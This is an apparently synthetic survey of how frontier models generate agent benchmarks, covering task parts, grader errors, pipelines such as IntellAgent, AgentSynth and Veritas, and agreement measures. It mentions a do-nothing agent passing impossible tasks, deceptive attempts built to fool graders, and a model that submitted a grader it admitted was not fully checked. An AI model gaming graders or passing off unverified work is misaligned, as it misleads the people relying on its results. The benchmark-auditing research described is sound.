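# Building agent benchmarks with a frontier model: generation errors, human checking and the limits on dataset size

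## What a model-generated agent benchmark is

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track progress. For a long time, most benchmarks for language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) consisted of questions, and answers were scored by comparing them with a key. An agent benchmark tests a model working as an agent, which means that it calls tools, runs code, edits files or changes records in a database, usually over many steps. The scoring rule is then used to determine whether the model succeeded.

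Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that agent benchmarks are harder to score than question-answer tests. A program can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the right label, but an agent produces an outcome, such as a repaired program or a changed booking, which can be correct in many forms. Someone also has to build a working environment for the agent to operate in.

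In a model-generated agent benchmark, a language model, called the generator, writes some or all of this material. The generator is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable language models available at the time. Programs, other models and people then check what it wrote for faults. A task is only a candidate until it has passed every check.

### The four parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and the evaluation logic, or grader. An airline example from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) illustrates these parts. A customer contacts an airline's chatbot to change reservation RES12345, asks about adding travel insurance, then decides to cancel and asks about the refund. The chatbot is the agent under test, and a second language model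 plays the customer.

1. The *instruction* sets out what the customer wants. In a conversational task like this one it goes to the simulated customer, so the agent learns of it only by talking.
2. The *environment* is everything the agent can see or change, in a definite starting state. Here that means a database containing the customer's record and RES12345, tools for looking up and altering reservations, and the airline's written policy.
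3. The *reference solution* is the answer or sequence of actions that the benchmark treats as correct. The agent should request the user ID, explain that the customer cannot add insurance during a modification, ask why the customer is cancelling, and state that the refund will reach the original payment method within 5 to 7 business days.
4. The *grader* is the program or model that decides whether an attempt passes. Many papers call it a verifier.

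In Koren and colleagues' notation, a task consists of a description, an expected behavior and an initial database state, with no separate term for the grader. But the choice of grader changes what the task measures. A common choice is final-state evaluation, described by Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) in *A Matter of TASTE*. A program runs the reference tool calls, saves the resulting database as the target, and passes any attempt that ends in an equivalent state. This has the advantage that many routes can count as correct. For RES12345, though, the program would check only whether the reservation ends up cancelled and the other records are as they should be, so an agent that said nothing about insurance would pass.

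A grader that reads the conversation can catch the omission. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) uses a language model to read the conversation and list the policies that the agent broke. Levi and Kadar found that every model they tested had trouble with rules about getting the user's consent. τ-bench, the hand-written set of airline and retail tasks that much of this work builds on, does not test those rules, because its grader checks only the final database. With a grader like IntellAgent's, however, every score depends on a model's reading of a transcript.

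### How sound parts make an unfair task

A task can be unfair even when each of its four parts looks fine by itself. In the RES12345 example, the generator might fill in the database with a week-old ticket and no insurance, which is an ordinary record. But *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the airline's policy as allowing cancellation only under certain conditions, such as a booking less than 24 hours old or insurance. If this ticket meets none of the conditions, an agent that follows the policy will refuse to cancel it. The target database shows the reservation as cancelled, so the grader, comparing the two databases as intended, fails that agent and passes one that ignores the policy and cancels.

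Something very close to this happened in τ-bench, which has human-written tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of the airline set, which keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks, lists answer keys that cancel flights the policy does not allow anyone to cancel. Cuadron and colleagues describe a reference solution that sends a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy requires the customer to change or cancel the reservation first and this customer wanted to do neither. In another case, a new booking could properly include either no checked bags or three free ones, but the reference solution allowed only the booking with none. An agent that added the free bags would lose the point for a valid solution, which is a false rejection.

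The opposite mistake is a false acceptance, where the grader passes an invalid solution. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. The customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. Their do-nothing agent scored 38%, more than an agent running on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in 2024.

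Zhu and colleagues turn these failures into two conditions that a rigorous benchmark has to meet:

$$\text{agent has the ability} \iff \text{agent solves the task} \iff \text{grader passes the attempt}$$

They call the left-hand equivalence task validity and the right-hand one outcome validity. Both equivalences run in two directions. The do-nothing agent breaks task validity because it succeeds without knowing the ticketing rules. The uncancellable ticket also breaks it, because an agent can know the rules perfectly and still be unable to succeed.

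Mismatches like these are hard to spot because a reviewer (a person who checks candidates) can read any one part closely and find nothing wrong. Tu and colleagues show two from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks that had already gone through several rounds of human validation. In one, the instruction names the file `ecg_1000hz.csv` while the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. In the other, the instruction asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the grader searches the list for ordinary drug names like "Foscarnet". An agent that followed the instruction exactly would fail. The benchmark's authors confirmed both defects. Tu and colleagues suspect that task authors become fixed on their own solution and stop noticing the choices they made in reaching it.

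### Why builders turned to models

Writing one of these tasks by hand is slow. Keren and colleagues list the steps: write the instruction, configure the environment, derive the right sequence of tool calls, then verify that the target state is consistent and that an agent can reach it. Koren and colleagues add that the work needs people who know the domain. This helps explain why hand-written sets are small. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Levi and Kadar's pipeline generated 1,000 tasks for each domain, using the same policies, tools and database schemas.

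The other pressure is saturation. Once strong models solve nearly every task in a fixed test, their scores no longer distinguish them, and the builder has to make a new test. Keren and colleagues built their generator, TASTE, to produce harder tasks in the domains of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original tasks, depending on the domain and on which model played the customer, and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the generated ones.

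A drop of that size may mean that the new tasks are harder or that some of them are broken, since an unsolvable task also lowers every score. Keren and colleagues have some evidence that the tasks are harder. Before raising the difficulty of a task, they require an agent with partial hints to solve its basic version. They also made the tasks harder on purpose, with vaguer and less cooperative customers and with decoy records in the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. Still, the two explanations call for opposite responses and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart, which is why so much of the effort in building a generated benchmark goes into checking it.

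### From generated questions to generated tasks

Models wrote plain test questions before they wrote agent tasks. In 2022 Perez and colleagues prompted language models to write test questions, and *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) counts this among the early efforts that gave the model no source text. A year later, *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023) had a model both write the questions and evaluate the answers. Model-generated tasks for tool use appeared at about the same time. For *ToolLLM* (2023), Qin, Liang and colleagues collected 16,464 real web services. They showed OpenAI's ChatGPT the documentation for a few services at a time, along with three examples written by experts, and had it invent requests that would need those services. ChatGPT then searched for a working sequence of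 calls for each request, which produced 126,486 pairs of request and solution. Most of this was training data rather than a test, but benchmark builders now use recognizably the same method.

These early generators were far weaker than current models, so their results are mainly of historical interest. It is still useful to know that the tests they generated tended to be easy. ChatGPT scored above 97% on the Language-Model-as-an-Examiner questions. *AutoBencher* (2024) had a model search for difficult questions, which brought ChatGPT's score down to about 60%. *SHELF* (2026) reports that Gill and colleagues made model-written versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new questions were valid under the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written originals.

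By 2025 builders were automating the whole sequence. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (2025) reduces it to two prompts, one to generate a test item with certain attributes and one to judge the answer. IntellAgent, from January 2025, covers full customer-service conversations and needs a longer chain of steps. All six models that Levi and Kadar tested scored higher on its tasks than on τ-bench in both domains. This fits the older pattern, but the two benchmarks also grade differently, and τ-bench has the faulty answer keys already described. TASTE, from May 2026, reverses the usual order by sampling a sequence of tool calls first and then having a model write a customer's story to fit it. This way the set covers many combinations of tools, not only those an author thought of.

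### Writing, checking and grading

A language model can write tasks, check existing tasks, and grade an agent's attempts. In conversational benchmarks, a model usually plays the customer as well. A writing mistake produces a faulty candidate task, which a later check may still catch. A checking mistake either lets a faulty candidate through or rejects a good one. A grading mistake gives an attempt the wrong score, even if the task is sound.

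One model can fill all three roles, and ToolLLM came close to this in 2023. It used ChatGPT to write the requests, search for working solutions and power the automatic evaluator, and it dropped from the training set any request ChatGPT could not solve. In IntellAgent, GPT-4o wrote the tasks, played the customer and judged the conversations. TASTE has models write and check the tasks but leaves the grading to a program that compares final states. This separates the roles more cleanly, but not completely, because the target state comes from tool calls whose details a model filled in. If the model got those details wrong, the program will grade against the wrong target. Sharing roles may also introduce self-bias, the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote or grades.

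Builders need to know how good the checking is, whoever does it, and two common measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the checker flags. Suppose 30 of 200 candidate tasks are faulty, and a checker flags 20 tasks, 15 of which are faulty. Its precision is 15/20, or 75%, and its recall is 15/30, or 50%.

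Both calculations assume a complete list of the faulty tasks, which nobody has in practice. Tu and colleagues had this problem when they compared the findings of five models with the corrections that experts had made to a set of human-written bioinformatics tasks. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this but the experts had not, so a finding that looks correct counts as a false alarm when measured against the experts' list. For this reason, Tu and colleagues call their figure a rate of alignment with human reviewers rather than precision.

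The third measure, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement between two judges after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Say two reviewers each examine the same 100 candidates and each call 10 of them faulty. They agree on 4 of the faulty ones and on 84 sound ones, so $p_o = 0.88$, which sounds excellent. But two people who each marked 10 candidates in 100 at random would agree $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ of the time. Kappa is therefore $(0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these reviewers mostly disagree about which tasks are faulty.

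The same arithmetic applies when a model does the grading. Qin and colleagues reported that their ChatGPT evaluator agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on whether an attempt had passed. That agreement rate would give a kappa of about 0.74 if the evaluator and the annotators each passed half the attempts, but only about 0.28 if each passed 90% of them.

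## Having a model write the task, the answer and the grader

IntellAgent is a good pipeline to follow from end to end because it starts with only two inputs, and a model writes nearly everything else. The inputs are a company's policy document (or the chatbot's prompt, if it contains the policy) and the database schema, meaning the tables and fields without any customer data.

### One pipeline, step by step

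The pipeline first splits the policy into flows, such as booking a flight or cancelling a reservation, and lists the rules that matter in each. Koren and colleagues describe this step, while in the original paper, Levi and Kadar go straight from the policy to a list of rules.

Next, a model rates the difficulty of each rule and scores every pair of rules from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. These ratings form a graph, with the rules as nodes and the pair scores as edge weights. A policy with 40 rules has 780 pairs, which may be why the pipeline uses GPT-4o-mini for pair scoring, a cheaper model than the GPT-4o it uses elsewhere.

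To choose the rules for one task, a program draws a target difficulty (from 2 to 11 in Levi and Kadar's experiments) and a first rule, both uniformly at random. It then takes a random walk on the graph. From rule $g$ it moves to rule $h$ with probability

$$P(h \mid g) = \frac{E_{gh}}{\sum_{k} E_{gk}}$$

where $E_{gh}$ is the weight of the edge between them. Suppose the walk is at the rule against adding insurance during a modification, and this rule has edges of weight 9, 5 and 1 to three others. The walk moves to them with probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7%. It stops once the difficulties of the rules it has collected reach the target.

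Because the first rule is drawn uniformly, an obscure rule is as likely to be the starting point as a familiar one. The weighted steps that follow are meant to keep the combination believable. Levi and Kadar compared this weighted walk with two alternatives, starting all three from the insurance rule. Choosing the next rule uniformly gave a rule about refund timing and one about cabin classes, which have little to do with each other. Always following the heaviest edge gave three rules about modifying a reservation. The weighted walk gave the insurance rule, the rule that the agent needs the user and reservation IDs before a modification, and the rule that only a whole, unflown trip can be cancelled. Those rules can support a story in which a customer sets out to change a booking and ends up cancelling it, much like the one about RES12345. The weights are a model's guesses about what customers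 talk about. Levi and Kadar suggest estimating them from real conversations, but left that for future work.

A model then takes the sampled rules and writes a customer request to which they apply, and describes how the agent should behave. The first version uses symbols instead of names and numbers. Levi and Kadar print one retail example in full, event 43, which has a difficulty of 5 and two rules. The agent must verify a customer's identity before changing the default address, and it must refuse any request that concerns another customer. In the symbolic version, U1 wants to change an address from A1 to A2. Partway through, U1 asks about a recent order O1 that belongs to a spouse, U2, and claims to have authority to see it. U1 then returns to the address change.

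In the last step, the model fills in the database. It goes through the symbols one at a time, inserts suitable rows and puts the new data into the story. U1 becomes `emma_jones_4829` of 123 Elm Street, Seattle, and O1 becomes order #09274620 in the record of `liam_smith_9274`. Inserting the rows first helps keep the story and the database consistent, because the names in the story come from existing rows. This step is also the hardest for the model. Koren and colleagues ran the pipeline with generators as small as Llama-3.2-1B. They kept GPT-4o for this step throughout because the weak models, which could extract rules and write requests and expected behavior, could not complete it reliably.

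Even with GPT-4o, event 43 has two defects. Two colors of yoga mat in the product table share one item number, and the new address in the finished story is still the placeholder A2, so the model that plays the customer would have to make up an address. IntellAgent can still grade the event because its grader reads the conversation, but a grader that compared final databases would have no new address to compare against.

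Once the event is complete, the simulated customer talks to the agent under test. The customer model is given the expected behavior and ends the conversation when the agent has succeeded or broken a rule. A separate critique model then checks the customer's reason for stopping. If the reason is wrong, the conversation resumes. Otherwise, the critique lists the rules that the conversation tested and the ones the agent broke. This protects against an error by the simulated customer deciding the result, although both models are GPT-4o.

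Levi and Kadar's main evidence that this approach works is that six models' scores on the generated tasks correlate with their τ-bench scores, at 0.98 for airline and 0.92 for retail. This is evidence that the tasks rank models correctly, but very little evidence of how many tasks are sound. If a fixed share of the generated tasks were impossible for every model, each score would shrink by the same factor and the correlation would not change.

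### Starting from sources or from nothing

IntellAgent takes its rules from a source and invents its customers. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with less. It generates tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The generator is given a screenshot of an Ubuntu desktop and a randomly chosen persona, and is asked to propose something that person might do. *ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its generator more material, including documents about each application and access to a live copy of the environment. Its tasks are meant for training rather than a benchmark, but the generation problem is the same.

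Sources mainly make a model less likely to write tasks about things that do not exist, such as a menu or a file, because it has read the documentation and can look at the running program. However, the tasks can only be as varied as the sources. A model without sources tends to repeat itself when asked for a simple computer task a thousand times. The personas are meant to prevent this, and they seem to influence the tasks as intended, since human annotators judged 94% of a sample of 100 AgentSynth tasks relevant to the persona. But they judged only 91% feasible and realistic, even though an agent had already carried out every subtask. A single question covered both qualities, so some of the other 9% may be feasible but unrealistic.

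### Writing the question first or last

Xie and colleagues compared AgentSynth, which writes the full instruction last, with the more natural method of thinking of a hard task and then solving it. In this baseline, a model wrote an instruction meant to take 5–10, 10–20 or 20–30 actions, an agent attempted it, and the researchers kept the task only if the agent finished. GPT-5.1, with added planning software, then attempted the tasks from both methods.

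| | Easy (level 1) | Medium (level 3) | Hard (level 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction first: generation succeeded | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| Instruction first: GPT-5.1 solved the task | 60% | 51% | 48% |
| Instruction last: generation succeeded | 65% | 57% | 52% |
| Instruction last: GPT-5.1 solved the task | 62% | 20% | 14% |

When the instruction was written first, nearly nine in ten of the hard tasks were lost, and those that remained were not especially hard. This is a selection effect, because the builder keeps a task only if a model can already solve it, which filters out the hard tasks the builder wanted.

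AgentSynth avoids this by having the generator solve only simple subtasks. One model proposes a subtask, and an agent attempts it in at most 10 steps. A checking model picks out the most relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. If the agent only got partway, another model rewrites the subtask to describe what the agent did. The next subtask builds on the current state of the desktop, and the process repeats. A model then merges the first few subtasks into one instruction. From level 1, which uses one subtask, to level 6, which uses six, the average task length grows from 5 steps to 45 and the average number of applications from 1.2 to 3.3. The agent under test sees only the merged instruction, so it has to work out the steps that the generator took one at a time.

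Writing the instruction last protects against impossible tasks, because a working route already exists. TASTE also samples its tool calls before writing the customer's story. Xie and colleagues mention two more pipelines, OS-Genesis and Learn-by-interact, that define a task by looking back at what an agent did. The weak point of this order is turning the route into an instruction. AgentSynth's merging model leaves out step-level detail on purpose, and if it drops a file name that the check depends on, the task becomes unfair even though an agent has completed it.

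Errors can also build up along a chain of subtasks. If each subtask that passes the check has a 3% chance of being faulty, a chain of six has a chance of $1 - 0.97^6$, or about 17%, of containing at least one faulty subtask. AgentSynth's checking model is good, but less reliable than this example assumes. Its verdicts matched human judgment on 88% of the sampled trajectories, and when Xie and colleagues altered successful runs so that they narrowly missed the goal, it still passed 12% of them.

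GPT-5.1's fall from 62% to 14% could therefore reflect harder tasks, broken tasks or both. People solved 70% of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks, so most of those tasks are possible and breakage cannot explain the whole fall. It could explain part of it, since nobody knows why people failed the other 30%.

Lv and colleagues chain tasks differently. They take tasks in one application that the agent they are training can already do, such as several edits to the same spreadsheet, and join the goals and graders into a single harder task. A program can therefore still grade the long task, whereas AgentSynth has to use its checking model again to score the final attempts. The joined graders have to be compatible. If one goal is to save a file under a certain name and the next is to rename it, the first grader will fail an agent that did both. Lv and colleagues also do the reverse, splitting a failed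 task into easier ones around the point where the agent first went wrong.

### Why a grader is harder to write than a solution

A grader has to separate all the valid solutions from all the invalid ones, while a solver only has to find one valid solution. The grader's author also has to write it before any agent has attempted the task. In a task to cancel an order, for example, one agent might find the customer by email and another by name and postcode. One might read the whole order history first, and another might go straight to the order. The grader should pass all of these agents but fail one that cancels the wrong order.

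In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can write graders. They gave a model the same instruction and environment that a solver would receive and had it write a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any attempt. Then they ran the program on attempts the model had never seen.

The 222 tasks come from six existing agent benchmarks. The grader checks function calls in 95 tasks, an interaction or the state of an environment in 80, and a change to a code repository in 47. The tasks have 4,993 hidden cases in total. The 1,566 valid cases consist of the 222 reference solutions, 840 versions with cosmetic changes and 504 that use a different implementation or route. The 3,427 invalid cases consist of 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished attempts and near misses, and 798 deliberately deceptive attempts.

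The labels on these cases have to be right, so Yin and colleagues first tested the graders that came with the source benchmarks. They dropped 45 of the initial 267 tasks because of defects in the original material. This removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, mostly because the program that reads its test output counts skipped tests as passed. In the remaining graders, they removed or altered one check at a time, in 1,410 combinations, and confirmed that at least one hidden case always exposed the change.

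They score a model's graders with

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 100$$

where the true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of valid attempts that the graders accept and the true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of invalid attempts that they reject, both averaged over tasks. A grader that accepts everything gets 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. One that rejects everything also gets 0, and a perfect grader gets 100.

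Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same harness, the software that manages a model's tool calls. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.1, from a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6% (each figure is rounded separately). Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 54.0, and the lowest score was 10.6. Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2 when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, which was the best result of all 36 combinations of model and harness.

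Graders written by the 19 models rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid attempts but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones, so false rejection is the main fault of generated graders. The rate varied by type of task. On function calls, the graders accepted an average of 79.2% of valid attempts, and eight models' graders accepted valid attempts at a higher rate than they rejected invalid ones. The average acceptance rate for valid attempts was 40.2% on code and 27.7% on interactions and environment states, where no model exceeded 50%. That last group includes the customer-service tasks that many generated benchmarks imitate.

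A grader needs to accept valid attempts as well as reject deceptive ones. On the state tasks, the graders that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted none of the deceptive attempts but only 23.0% of the valid ones.

Most false rejections come from graders that reject every attempt at their task, valid or not. For the nine models with detailed records, such graders account for 87.9–96.0% of all false rejections. Benchmark builders can catch these graders by running each one on the reference solution, which VerifierBench withholds but builders usually have. This check can miss graders that reject only some valid attempts. In a separate batch of 222 graders by GPT-6 Astra, between 69 and 76 accepted no valid attempt, depending on the settings, and another 16 to 23 accepted only some. If a builder discarded the graders that accepted none, between 11% and 16% of the rest would still reject some valid attempts.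 Detecting false acceptances would require a separate test.

### The query missing from the list

Yin and colleagues trace one of these failures in detail. In a banking task from τ²-bench, the agent has to submit the card application that a customer requested and record the reason for a closure. It may also use a read-only query that shows the customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a grader that failed any attempt that used a tool outside an allowlist (a list of permitted tools). Restricting tools is sensible because an agent should not make unrelated changes to someone's account, but the allowlist left out the dispute query, which is in the public tool list.

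The valid hidden attempts include that query. The grader rejected all nine as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" without replaying them to check their effect on the database. A query that only reads data cannot change the database, so a comparison of final states would not have counted it as an error.

GPT-6 Astra tested the grader before submitting it. It wrote its own example of a correct attempt, but the example did not use the dispute query either. The test could not have exposed the gap, because the example and the allowlist came from the same idea of how to do the task. The model had also already used all 20 environment runs it was allowed for exploring and testing, so the grader could not replay the example and returned FAIL. The model acknowledged that it had not finished checking a correct attempt, but submitted the grader anyway.

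Testing the grader on incorrect attempts doesn't reveal this kind of fault. An incorrect attempt can break both a real requirement and the invented one, so the rejection looks right whichever one caused it.

The same blind spot can remain even when every test passes, a problem Yin and colleagues call confirmatory self-testing. For a bug in Django, a web framework, one of GPT-6 Astra's graders failed any patch that touched a file named `__init__.py`. The model's own example fix passed because it edited `query.py`, but the grader rejected all four valid hidden patches because each edited an `__init__.py` file. In a different harness, the same model wrote a grader without this ban, and it accepted all four patches and still rejected all ten invalid ones. In a retail task, another grader had to count three office items, but its keyword list lacked the word "headphones", so it found only two and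 rejected every valid attempt.

Yin and colleagues picked 16 such graders to illustrate the failures, so they show how false rejections arise but not how common each cause is. They also show why running more tests of the same kind would not help. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high did not help either, changing its score by +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in the other. In the first harness, it also increased the number of tasks on which the model exceeded its limit of 20 runs from 4 to 77, out of 127.

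They advise tracing each condition in a grader back to the instruction, the tool definitions or the environment's rules, then testing it with a valid attempt that varies something these sources leave unspecified. They did not measure how well this works. A pipeline that writes the task and the grader together can at least run the task and check the grader's output. In ScaleCUA, one model proposes both, a second reviews them for ambiguity and faulty logic, and a third does a dry run in the live environment to check whether the goal is reachable and the grader gives the right verdict. A dry run should catch a grader that rejects everything, but it may follow only one route, so it could easily fail to catch an allowlist that is missing one query.

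### What Veritas improves

In November 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, presented a harness designed for writing graders. It adds three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

1. An *evidence header* lists what the grader will be able to see when it runs, such as the messages and the database before and after. When a database record can settle a requirement, the record decides. In one banking task, plain OpenCode's grader accepted a conversation that mentioned a date of birth as proof that the agent had verified the customer. Veritas's grader looked for the verification record, found none and correctly failed the attempt.
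2. A *rule library* holds 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines, for requirements that the task text leaves out. The model searches it like a folder of files and uses only the rules that apply.
3. Nine *authoring principles* stand in for the tests that a programmer would normally run. One is to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct attempts from wrong ones.

The rule library changed the grader's result in an airline case much like the baggage dispute in τ-bench. A silver member books a basic-economy ticket and wants to use the full free baggage allowance. Claude Code, which wrote the grader, did not have the airline's policy. Without the library, it saw that no basic-economy booking in the existing reservations had any bags and concluded that the allowance was zero. Its grader then failed a correct booking with one free bag. With the library, it found a rule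 that ties the allowance to membership and worked out that the member gets one bag, so its grader passed the booking. A benchmark builder would normally have the policy, so this gain may not carry over.

Zhang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the generated graders' verdicts agreed with the official ones, counting a missing verdict as wrong. Every harness in this comparison ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

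| Benchmark | Plain OpenCode | Best of seven plain harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas comes first in every row, but its lead over the best plain harness is only 0.03 to 0.08, and two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083. The improvement over plain OpenCode is easier to believe, especially on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, which Zhang and colleagues added after fixing the design. The advantage also depends on the model. Veritas beat the vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it lost to OpenAI's Codex on the three that Zhang and colleagues could compare.

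The authoring principles mattered most. When Zhang and colleagues removed them and kept the other two additions, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode. The model still had the extra information and used it to write more conditions, which rejected more correct attempts. Removing the rule library lowered kappa to 0.472, and removing the evidence header lowered it to 0.726.

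False rejection remains the main problem. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's graders correctly failed 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. This agrees with VerifierBench, although the two papers share authors and so are not fully independent. The official graders, which did not come from these pipelines, tend instead to accept incorrect attempts. On 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the official grader failed an empty attempt but passed at least one that was wrong by a single step or value.

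Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, on between 33 and 138 tasks per benchmark. They constructed most of the attempts they graded, such as a reference solution, an empty run or a damaged output file, and they warn that real agents' attempts may be harder to judge. After removing the faults they could find, they also treated the official verdicts as correct, so a generated grader loses points when it rightly rejects an attempt that the official grader wrongly accepts.

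## Kinds of error in generated tasks and how often they occur

A generated task can have errors in its instruction, environment, reference solution or grader, such as a grader that rejects valid work. One way to sort these errors is by which part needs to change to repair the task. An error does not always fit a single category, because many errors are mismatches between two parts and the builder could change either one.

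### Errors by part of the task

Some instructions are too vague for an agent to tell when the job is finished. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write text descriptions of scenes, mostly laboratories, offices and other workplaces, along with tasks for agents to do in them. Their reviewers rejected an instruction to clean everything in a room, including the ceiling and the small ornaments on the shelf.

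Other instructions are impossible to carry out. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that is not model-generated. The task concerns the computer's battery percentage, but the agent works on a virtual machine with no battery. A builder could fix this by rewriting the instruction or simulating a battery, so the error could equally count as an environment fault.

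An instruction can also contain things the customer would not know. For *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) generated customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer is anxious, annoyed or excited. In 23 tasks, the instruction gave the customer an internal code such as a payment ID, which the researchers replaced with something a real customer could supply, like the last four digits of a card.

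The environment may contradict what the task is supposed to test. Wang and colleagues wanted one GroundAct candidate to test whether agents notice that an object is too heavy for one of them to move alone, but the object was a 30 kg cabinet and a single agent can carry 50 kg. The task is solvable, but its results would count as evidence about collaboration even though it requires none.

A subtler environment fault is a tool that reports an action that never happened. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found one in MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records. (This is also an existing benchmark, not a model-generated one.) When an agent tries to write to a patient's record, it gets the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code performs the write. The designers chose this simplification and documented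 it in their paper, but the agent has no way of knowing about it. An agent that reads the record back to check its work won't find its change, and may reasonably decide to try again.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found the reverse in τ²-bench, where a tool does something that its documentation rules out. The documentation for adding mobile data requires an active phone line, but someone had commented out the code that enforces this. A test call on a suspended line added 40 GB and billed the customer $80. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, so it may have affected few scores. But the grader rewarded all 1,120 runs that the researchers built to trigger it. A reviewer who reads only the instruction and the reference solution would have no reason to suspect either tool.

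Errors in the reference solution can be very small. In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used models to write spoken requests, many set in India, and the tool calls that should answer them. For some location requests, the reference call names a broad region such as Chennai instead of a precise locality such as Velachery. A grader that required an exact match would fail an agent that gave the correct locality. VoiceAgentBench uses GPT-4o-mini to judge the values, which may be less strict.

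Dong and colleagues give an example of a mismatched grader from WebArena, an existing benchmark of web tasks. The agent had to search the top ten posts of a forum for book recommendations that named a single book. It listed all five correctly, but the answer matcher marked it wrong. Generated graders can also be mismatched. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write the solution code and test cases together for the SkillGenBench benchmark. In the prompt, they warn the model that a test input containing "SettingManager" will not match code that looks for "Setting Manager", presumably because they had seen this error.

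Dong and colleagues also provide some evidence on how often each part is the cause, though again only for existing benchmarks. They examined 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of these (10.7%) the agent had succeeded and the grader was wrong, and in another 7 (4.7%) the task was broken. They could not settle 5 more. Wrong graders outnumbered broken tasks by about two to one, but this ratio depends heavily on the benchmark. All five wrong verdicts in WebArena came from the grader, while all five in AssistantBench, which runs on the live web, came from obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. Those tasks may well have worked when they were written. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it could not find false acceptances.

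### Five recurring faults in airline tasks

Koren and colleagues looked closely at what generators get wrong in a reference solution. They had Gemini-2-Flash score how well the expected behavior in each generated airline task followed the airline's policy. They then read the low-scoring tasks along with the judge's reasons, used GPT-5 to group the problems, and corrected the groups by hand. Koren and colleagues list five faults that kept coming up:

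1. *Invented steps.* A customer wants only to cancel a reservation, but the expected behavior has the agent begin by modifying it and asking for a payment method.
2. *Missing information.* In the same task, the agent never asks why the customer is cancelling, although the policy requires it.
3. *Missing confirmation.* A customer asks to update a passenger's name after a marriage, and the agent makes the change without getting explicit confirmation first.
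4. *Wrong compensation.* The expected behavior mishandles compensation. The $150 certificate in τ-bench was a mistake of this kind in a hand-written task.
5. *Forbidden actions.* In the name-change task, the agent also offers travel insurance at $30 per passenger, although the policy allows customers to buy insurance only when they first book.

These faults affect scores in different directions. If the expected behavior includes an invented step or a forbidden offer, a grader that follows it will fail an agent that obeys the policy, which is a false rejection. If the expected behavior leaves out a required confirmation, the grader will pass an agent that skips it, which is a false acceptance. Reviewing why good agents fail won't reveal this second error, because agents that ask for the confirmation also pass.

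Koren and colleagues do not say how common each fault is. Their list pools faults in tasks from five generators, from GPT-5.4 to Llama-3.2-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Weak generators may account for much of the list, since all three judges gave the GPT-5.4 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet tasks higher average scores for following the policy than the Llama tasks.

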